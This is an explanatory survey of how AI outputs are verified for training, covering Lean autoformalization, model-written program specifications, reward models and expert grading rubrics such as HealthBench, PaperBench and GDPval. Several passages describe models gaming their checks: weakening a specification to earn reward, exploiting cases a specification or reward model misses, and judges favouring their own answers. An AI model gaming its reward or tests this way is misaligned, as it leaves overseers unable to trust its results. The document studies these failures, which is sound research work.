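People have stated only a tiny fraction of mathematics in Lean. Autoformalization is the use of a model to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In the easier one, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and the model only has to turn a written proof into one that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the model must translate everything, including the definitions and the theorem, without changing the meaning.

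Lean can check whether a model succeeded at the first task but not at the second. Even in the first, a formal proof that passes Lean doesn't show that the written proof was right, since the model may have repaired it or found a different one. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the result is correct, though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. Both judgments can be right, because Lean's kernel checked only the formal proof.

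Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a perfect translator for every text, but it doesn't indicate how often a good translator will fail on ordinary papers.

### Why AlphaProof could use bad translations

AlphaProof needed millions of practice problems, far more than people had formalized. DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems into formal statements, and it produced about 80 million statements from about 1 million problems. The system then tried to prove or disprove each statement, choosing tactics one at a time, while Lean checked the results. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, which encouraged short proofs. The main training run took about 80,000 processor-days.

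Many of the translations were probably wrong. DAIR.AI's summary, also titled *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, gives the translator's success rate as 60% with one attempt. Hubert and colleagues kept the statements whether or not they were faithful, because even a mistranslated problem is a definite claim that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving.

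A proof of a mistranslated problem earns no marks, so DeepMind tested the system on benchmarks that people had formalized entirely by hand. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts formalized the five problems outside geometry as soon as the organisers released them, and AlphaProof proved three. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

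### Compiling and being faithful

A translation that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 400 Python programs into TLA+, a formal language that describes a program as a series of states. An automatic checker tested whether each translation ran. To measure how faithful it was to the original program, the researchers compared its states with those of a reference translation that three experienced programmers had corrected by hand.

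DeepSeek-V3 did best. With no examples in its prompt, it produced a translation that ran within three tries for 61% of the programs, but on average its translations reproduced only 4% of the reference states. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the first figure to 66% and the second to 50%. Part of the increase in the second figure may come from style, because the comparison matches individual variables and a correct translation that arranged them differently would score badly. The models are also old by now. Still, checking only whether the translations ran would have shown little difference between the two prompts.

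Judging whether a formal statement is faithful to the original is harder than checking that it compiles, because no program has access to what the author meant. An expert usually reads the statement to judge this, which may take less training than one would expect. Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check whether AI had formalized his own papers correctly. But he already knew exactly what his theorems were supposed to mean, and someone from outside the field would find it harder.

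Another method is to prove that the model's statement is equivalent to one written by an expert. A successful proof gives a firm answer, but the proofs are hard and the expert must write their statement first. For programs, testing the statement on examples takes less work.

### Specifications written by models

A program specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. The sorting requirement above is a postcondition. A model that could write good specifications from plain-language descriptions could supply verifiers for many programming tasks.

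*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models at this. The specifications are short Python functions, so a computer can run them on examples without proving anything. For 2,347 programming exercises, other models wrote inputs, and the website that hosts the exercises supplied the right outputs or rejected the inputs as invalid. Wrong outputs came from running faulty solutions. Each exercise had about 215 cases, and a specification passed only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one.

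The team also used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where the specification had to accept the repaired code and reject the original buggy code.

| Model and task | Accepts all valid cases | Rejects all invalid cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, exercises | 81.9% | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, exercises | 88.0% | 54.6% | 47.8% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet, exercises | 84.8% | 47.5% | 41.8% |
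| Claude-4.5-Sonnet, SWE-bench | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, SWE-bench | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |

On the exercises, the specifications were usually too weak. They accepted some wrong answers or invalid inputs much more often than they rejected something valid. The same models were much better at writing programs. Claude-4.5-Sonnet solved 91.3% of the exercises but wrote a passing specification for only 41.8%.

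That comparison makes the specifications look worse than they were, because one mistake in more than 200 cases counts as failure. With partial credit, Claude's specifications scored 91.3% and its solutions 95.4%. Whether partial credit is fair depends on how the specifications are used. One wrongly accepted case may not matter when someone is choosing the best of several programs, and the specifications did improve such choices slightly. It matters more in training, where a model can learn to exploit the case the specification misses.

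Some specifications had errors that a careful reader would notice. One exercise asks for a program that replaces every full stop in an internet address with "[.]". A model wrote a correct program, then wrote a specification that forbade any full stop in the output, even though each "[.]" contains one.

The SWE-bench figures partly measure a different skill, attaching checks to the right functions in a large project, and many attempts failed at that step. When the team supplied this connecting code on 198 of the tasks and asked only for the conditions, GPT-5-mini's pass rate rose from 24.2% to 59.6%.

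### When the proof is harder than the specification

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked language models to write specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant with a long record in checking software. They spent several person-weeks writing complete reference specifications for the 164 problems of HumanEval. In one problem, the program must sort only every third number in a list. The reference specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, the numbers at the other positions to stay where they were, and every third number to be in order.

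A model has to write a proof that a Rocq specification accepts a correct answer, because the specification can't simply be run on an example. Rocq then checks the proof. Each specification had to accept an average of 756 correct answers in this way. It also had to reject 10 wrong answers, which the researchers made by altering the reference program and recording where its output changed.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% of its specifications passing both stages. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last with 1.22%. These figures are hard to interpret because models also struggled to write proofs for the experts' reference specifications. The best model, again Gemini, completed every required proof for only 30.49% of the problems. Many of the failures therefore probably came from weak proofs rather than bad specifications, so Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

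The test for wrong answers may be too lenient. A model first predicts whether the specification would accept the wrong answer, and the researchers ask for a proof only if it predicts that it would. If the model incorrectly predicts that it would not, the specification passes the test.

### Testing a specification before writing the program

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, avoid these proofs by testing specifications with random values. Their system, LeetProof, takes a description in English and produces a specification, a program and a Lean proof that the two match. A model first drafts the specification and about ten examples. For each example, the system checks three things:

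- **The input is allowed:** it satisfies the precondition.
- **The expected output is allowed:** it satisfies the postcondition.
- **No other output is allowed:** random search finds no different output that also satisfies the postcondition.

If a check fails, the model revises its draft before anyone works on a program. One task was to decide whether a list had been in order before someone moved some numbers from one end to the other. The draft required only that the list have this property if the program answered "true", so a program that always answered "false" would satisfy it. The third check found the problem at once, because the draft allowed "false" for the list [1, 2, 3]. The corrected version requires "true" exactly when the list has the property.

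This check would also have caught the sorting program that returns nothing. But it only makes sense for tasks with one right output. A request for any route through a maze has many right outputs, so the check would reject a good specification. The examples can also be wrong, since a model that misunderstands the description may repeat the mistake in them.

LeetProof's specifications were 97.4% accurate on the VERINA benchmark. This result isn't directly comparable with those in CodeSpecBench, because the problems and measures differ and LeetProof lets the model correct its drafts. The random tests also revealed defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and a second benchmark, CLEVER. Other researchers had been using these specifications as the standard, but some left out requirements for the output and others stated them wrongly.

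A good specification can be a strong training signal, as long as the model can't edit it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with their proofs. A model could have earned an easy reward by weakening the specification, so the system compared the specification in every submission with the original. A submission that changed it scored lower than one that left it intact but had an incomplete proof. On a benchmark of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, the share of new tasks that the model completed with a full proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a simpler reward that gave no credit for partial proofs, the share reached only 71.0%.

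### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Xena sets out what a reader should ask before concluding that such a paper is correct. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
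4. Does a second kernel agree?

Computers can answer the last three questions, though not always easily. An ordinary machine ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend the mathematician checking it a machine with 96 processor cores. Answering the first question requires a reader who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, which was easy to discover and fix. But 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved, an error no kernel could have detected.

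OpenAI's papers had the same problem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had only published the code alongside the papers and had not claimed that it covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that the code compiled could easily have assumed that it did.

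Even code that states the main theorem can differ from the paper in its details. Avigad and colleagues, seven specialists in formal proof, report that many of the pairs of paper and code diverge "in subtle or significant ways". They also found most of the written papers impenetrable, which slows the comparison. A month after the release, people had not answered all four questions for many of the papers, although Xena had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

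Readers had to check the whole argument in the papers without Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of these papers because of a sign error, which Lean's kernel would normally catch. Three withdrawals are too few to show that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, especially since the code for some of those papers covers only part of the argument.

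## Reward models trained on human and model judgments

Nobody knows how to write a test suite or a formal statement for a good news summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. A reward model learns from many such judgments to score new answers. Its scores can be wrong because the judgments were bad, or because the model learned something from them that the judges didn't intend.

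### Turning comparisons into scores

To build a reward model, developers sample two or more answers to the same request from a language model and ask people which is better. They ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people compare more consistently than they score, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The developers then replace the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word.

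Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

probability that A is preferred = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the answer the person chose. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

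Suppose the network scores summary A at 1.5 and summary B at 0.5. The exponentials are about 4.48 and 1.65, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, which is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with an adjustment almost three times as large. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

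The gap therefore reflects how many people prefer A, which can differ from how much better A is. A serious factual error that only experts notice may lower a summary's score less than a clumsy opening sentence that everyone notices.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability at 73%, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. This kind of reward model therefore has no natural pass mark, and without one it has no TPR or TNR. Researchers usually report its accuracy on pairs instead, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

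### How much labelling it took

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real reward. On the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

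The researchers kept collecting comparisons as the robots and game-playing programs improved. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the program playing Pong, a tennis-like game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Reward models for language needed more labelling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and the training set for the reward model had 33,000 requests. Ranking saves time because one ranking of nine answers supplies 36 comparisons. The researchers also shifted all the reward model's scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. They trained a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion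 weights on human-written answers and then against the reward model. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgments they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. A reward model thus predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be more accurate. But no reward model can match everyone where people's preferences differ, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs reflects the preferences of a specific group.

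### Scoring each step

A judgment on a whole solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is *x*, then 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), which expands to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so *x* is 14. Suppose a model writes 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 instead and answers 7. An outcome reward model, which scores only whole solutions, learns from this example only that the solution failed. A process reward model scores every step, so it can learn that the steps were correct until the model expanded the bracket.

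Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The labellers could see the right final answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. They first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make each label more useful, the researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that their current reward model had scored highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

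The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If three steps get 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, the solution scores 0.28. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions from a model based on GPT-4 solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

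*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did without human labellers. A language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the method then compares the final answers with the answer key. The "hard" rule labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the "soft" rule labels it with the share of continuations that do.

Both rules can mislabel a step. If seven of eight continuations from the faulty line 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 answer 7, but one corrects the mistake and reaches the correct answer, 14, the soft label is 1/8 but the hard label is "good". A correct step in a difficult problem can also get a bad label if the model can't finish the problem from there. The labels measure this model's chances of success, which depend only partly on whether the step is right.

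Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of school-level problems by hand and found that the method's hard labels were most accurate with four continuations, at 86%. Accuracy fell with more continuations, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer by luck. Despite the labelling errors, training on step scores raised Mistral-7B from 28.6% to 33.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 31.3% when it trained with an outcome reward model. The method doesn't need people to label steps, but it still needs an answer key, so it can't extend process reward models to tasks without one.

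### Which step labels are best depends on the test

A third option is to have a judge model read each step and label it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared all three. The tests measured whether each reward model could find the first wrong step in a solution, and whether it could choose a solution with the right final answer from a set of eight solutions.

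| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The F1 score combines how often the model finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it recognises that a sound solution has none. Training on human labels gave the highest F1 score, with less than a third as much data as the other two kinds of label. On the second test the order was reversed, but the differences were small, and choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three.

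Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. The second test counts these as successes, so a reward model's score doesn't drop when it misses the faults. This may also be why Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K, since they too judged solutions by their final answers. Wang and colleagues suggest other reasons: their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 rather than the kind of model they were testing.

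Even the reward model trained on human labels found the first wrong step in only 30% of flawed solutions to the most difficult problems. Checking one kind of automatic label against another can improve the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge model's labels and the labels from continuations gave the same location for the error. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge model's labels.

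Recent audits suggest that automatic step labels still contain many mistakes. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people corrected 46 of 450 labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, people agreed with 84% of a judge model's labels on 50 attempts. The judge's labels agreed well with a stronger model's on whether final answers were right, but little better than chance on whether a reasoning step had added anything useful.

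Noisy labels matter more when a reward model is used to train another model than when it is used to choose between finished solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is unclear and the models being trained can exploit their errors.

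### Comparisons made by models

Models can supply the comparisons for ordinary reward models too. Anthropic tried this partly because of a fault in its human labels. Its contractors had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant sometimes went on being evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgments about harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They trained the assistant in two stages:

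1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices become the comparisons for a reward model, and the assistant trains against it.

People still wrote the principles and many of the harmful requests. They also made all the comparisons about helpfulness, which the researchers mixed with the model's comparisons about harm. Human raters then compared the finished assistants and found the new one less harmful than earlier assistants that were equally helpful.

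The second stage is an example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It helped even when the model giving the feedback was the one about to be trained. They also found that asking a language model for scores directly during training, with no separate reward model, worked better than the standard method.

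*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The main risk is that the model's judgments differ from people's in a consistent direction. Unrelated errors by 40 contractors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a single judge model that overrates confident answers will do so in every batch of labels. Finding such a bias requires at least some human judgments for comparison.

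### Reward models that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, whereas the reward models described so far output only a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a design in which the model receives a request and two answers, explains which answer is better, and ends with the letter A or B. The score comes from the probability the model gave to that letter.

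Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning. *S2J* (2025) describes the usual reward, which is 1 if the model's final letter matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded preference, which comes from a person or another model, serves as an answer key. The reward doesn't depend on the explanation, so the model can score 1 with bad reasoning, just as a mathematics model can when a program checks only its final number.

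*RRC* (2026) compared the two kinds by training both from the same small Llama model on the same comparisons. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but it lost much of this advantage when its probabilities were used as rewards. Once the model has written that A is better, it may be almost certain to end with "A", whether A is slightly better or far better, so the probability is a poor measure of the difference. *RRC* therefore builds the rewards from rankings instead.

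Liu and colleagues also find that generative reward models usually choose better than scoring networks built from the same language model, but take longer to run. How well they judge depends closely on how well the underlying model reasons. Some generative reward models write a list of criteria before judging, similar to the rubrics that experts write.

### Testing a reward model

The first widely used test of reward models was *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model must give the better answer the higher score. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

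*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models, with 1,865 requests. Most of the requests came from real chatbot conversations that earlier tests had not used. In five of the six subject areas, each request comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the first RewardBench.

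| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion weights) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The scores on precise instructions are striking because an ordinary program can do the task easily. A typical instruction is to answer without using the letter "u", and Malik and colleagues used short programs to check which answers followed the instructions. A small judge model, Qwen3-4B, scored 26.7% on the precise-instructions part in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), barely better than guessing, though it scored 80.4% on the first RewardBench. There is little reason to use a reward model to check a requirement that a program can check.

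Other parts of the benchmark needed different verifiers. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was right, and the researchers checked only some of these verdicts. For mathematics, they took the most common answer as correct and then checked every item by hand.

### Length and other biases

A reward model learns whatever predicts the judgments, including features unrelated to quality. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, perhaps because longer answers often contain more information. A network that only counted words would then be 70% accurate, about the same as OpenAI's reward models in 2022. A language model trained against it would learn to write longer answers. Liu and colleagues describe this bias toward length as pervasive in process reward models and list an explicit length penalty as one remedy.

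*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) explains that newer benchmarks include pairs in which length, formatting and style could mislead the reward model, because accuracy on ordinary pairs can't reveal this problem. It also describes JudgeBench, a benchmark of 620 pairs that test whether a judge can recognise the factually or logically correct answer.

Higher accuracy doesn't always mean less bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) argues this for social bias, and one of the models it studied had led the first RewardBench. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to the language model that a reward model starts from, so labelling comparisons carefully may not be enough to remove them.

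### Whether a good score predicts a useful reward model

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on several tasks. Those with higher scores on RewardBench 2 chose better, with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained a language model with each of 17 of the reward models, and the scores predicted the results much less well. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers gave poor results, mainly because they had been built from a different language model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

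Reward models are now tested on judging actions as well as written answers. In *OSReward* (2026), 27 judge models read records of AI agents using computers and decide whether each agent succeeded. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) introduces a similar test using recordings of real robots. Some of its labels remove credit when a robot undoes its own success, for instance by putting a cup on a shelf and then knocking it off. The paper concludes that before people use reward models to monitor robots or reward every step, the models must get better at detecting such reversals and at declining to judge when the camera doesn't show the decisive moment.

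It also argues that a reward model needs to be more accurate the harder a system optimizes against it. This fits the results from RewardBench 2. Choosing among 16 answers gives a system few chances to find one that the reward model overrates, while a training run may produce millions of answers.

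## Grading rubrics written by experts

A reward model's score doesn't show what an answer got right or wrong. With a rubric, an expert lists in advance what a good answer to a specific question should contain. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. This makes it possible to score work that has no answer key, such as a medical consultation or a research project. But the score may be wrong if the expert leaves out a criterion or writes a bad one, or if the judge model misapplies a good one.

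### Turning criteria into a score

Suppose a parent asks what to give a young child who has an ear infection, a fever and pain. A doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests a medicine for pain and fever | +7 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +5 |
| Asks about allergies and other medicines | +3 |
| Suggests aspirin | −8 |

The last criterion has negative points because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in children. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses the following rule, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026):

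score = (total points of the criteria the answer meets) / (total of the positive points).

The positive points here add up to 15. An answer that suggests ibuprofen and lists the warning signs, but asks no questions, scores 12/15, or 0.80. The same answer with aspirin instead of ibuprofen scores (7 + 5 − 8)/15, or 0.27. An answer that only recommends aspirin scores (7 − 8)/15, or −0.07. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and raises the average to zero if it is negative.

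Unlike a pass-or-fail test, a rubric can rank two imperfect answers, which is the fifth property on Wei's list. But the score depends on how the doctor weights each criterion. If the penalty for aspirin were 4 points, the second answer would score 0.53.

### HealthBench

According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics in HealthBench. The rubrics cover 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, with more than 48,000 criteria in total and about 11 per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians approved, recur across many. One example is whether the answer refers an emergency to urgent care. The judge model, GPT-4.1, grades one criterion at a time.

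To test the judge, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians mark answers against the 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 when compared with the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) defines macro F1 as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The averaging matters because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

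Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at a rate in the same range. At least two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained little of this disagreement. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information they needed, but no more likely when the medical question itself was uncertain. Fuller conversations might therefore make the verdicts more consistent, although ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

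The test of GPT-4.1 didn't cover the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, which make up most of the benchmark. Hisada and colleagues provide some evidence on those criteria. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had physicians mark 997 criteria. Nine judge configurations using 2026 models had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two physicians. The researchers compared the models with final verdicts, reached after a review had resolved the physicians' disagreements, but compared the physicians with each other before that review, so the higher scores don't show that the models judge better than a physician.

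### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) used rubrics for a much larger task. An AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its experiments, without seeing the rubric or the original authors' code. The benchmark then runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, so the agent can't simply hand in made-up results.

Each rubric is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper. The researchers divided this into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. A judge marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not met, and the score of each larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores below it.

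Suppose a rubric has one branch for writing the method, with weight 3, and one for matching the paper's main result, with weight 1. The agent meets two of the four equally weighted criteria in the first branch, scoring 50%, and fails the only criterion in the second. Its total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or 37.5%, although it has reproduced no result. Starace and colleagues wanted to give this kind of partial credit so that scores would reflect gradual progress. The best agent's average score of 21.0% in their main test therefore doesn't mean that it reproduced a fifth of the findings.

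The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and an author of the paper then corrected it over several rounds. Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. The researchers contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and struggled to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

Grading one attempt also took an expert tens of hours, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. They tested it on a set of hand-graded attempts to reproduce five papers, and it reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. They had not yet tested the judge on submissions designed to fool it, and this gap would matter more if someone used the scores for training.

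### GDPval

Experts can also compare finished pieces of work without writing criteria for the comparison. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the result may be a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides.

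For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. An expert who compares whole pieces of work can penalize mistakes that nobody anticipated, as well as poor layout or an unsuitable tone. However, the experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because models have recognizable styles.

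For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work. Experts have to repeat this work for every new model. A rubric also takes a long time to write, but a judge model can then apply it to any number of answers.

OpenAI therefore also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look because the measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automatic grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models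 favour their own answers.

### Rubrics as Rewards

A rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. They used the training procedure DeepSeek used for R1, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The researchers tried two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion and a program computes the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, but it has no fixed formula, so it is harder to see why an answer got its score.

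The best rubric method improved on a judge that gave a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The relative gains were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

Experts did not write the rubrics behind these results. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the science ones, working from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues used physicians' rubrics only in a smaller experiment, in which they trained the model on some HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

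| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for much of the improvement here. The best rubric added about four more points, and rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a model.

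GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench tests, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning what this judge rewards. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but doesn't have this problem, because each question has a fixed right answer.

Later work has used rubrics alongside other verifiers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that matched answers against a key when one existed and used rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either method alone.

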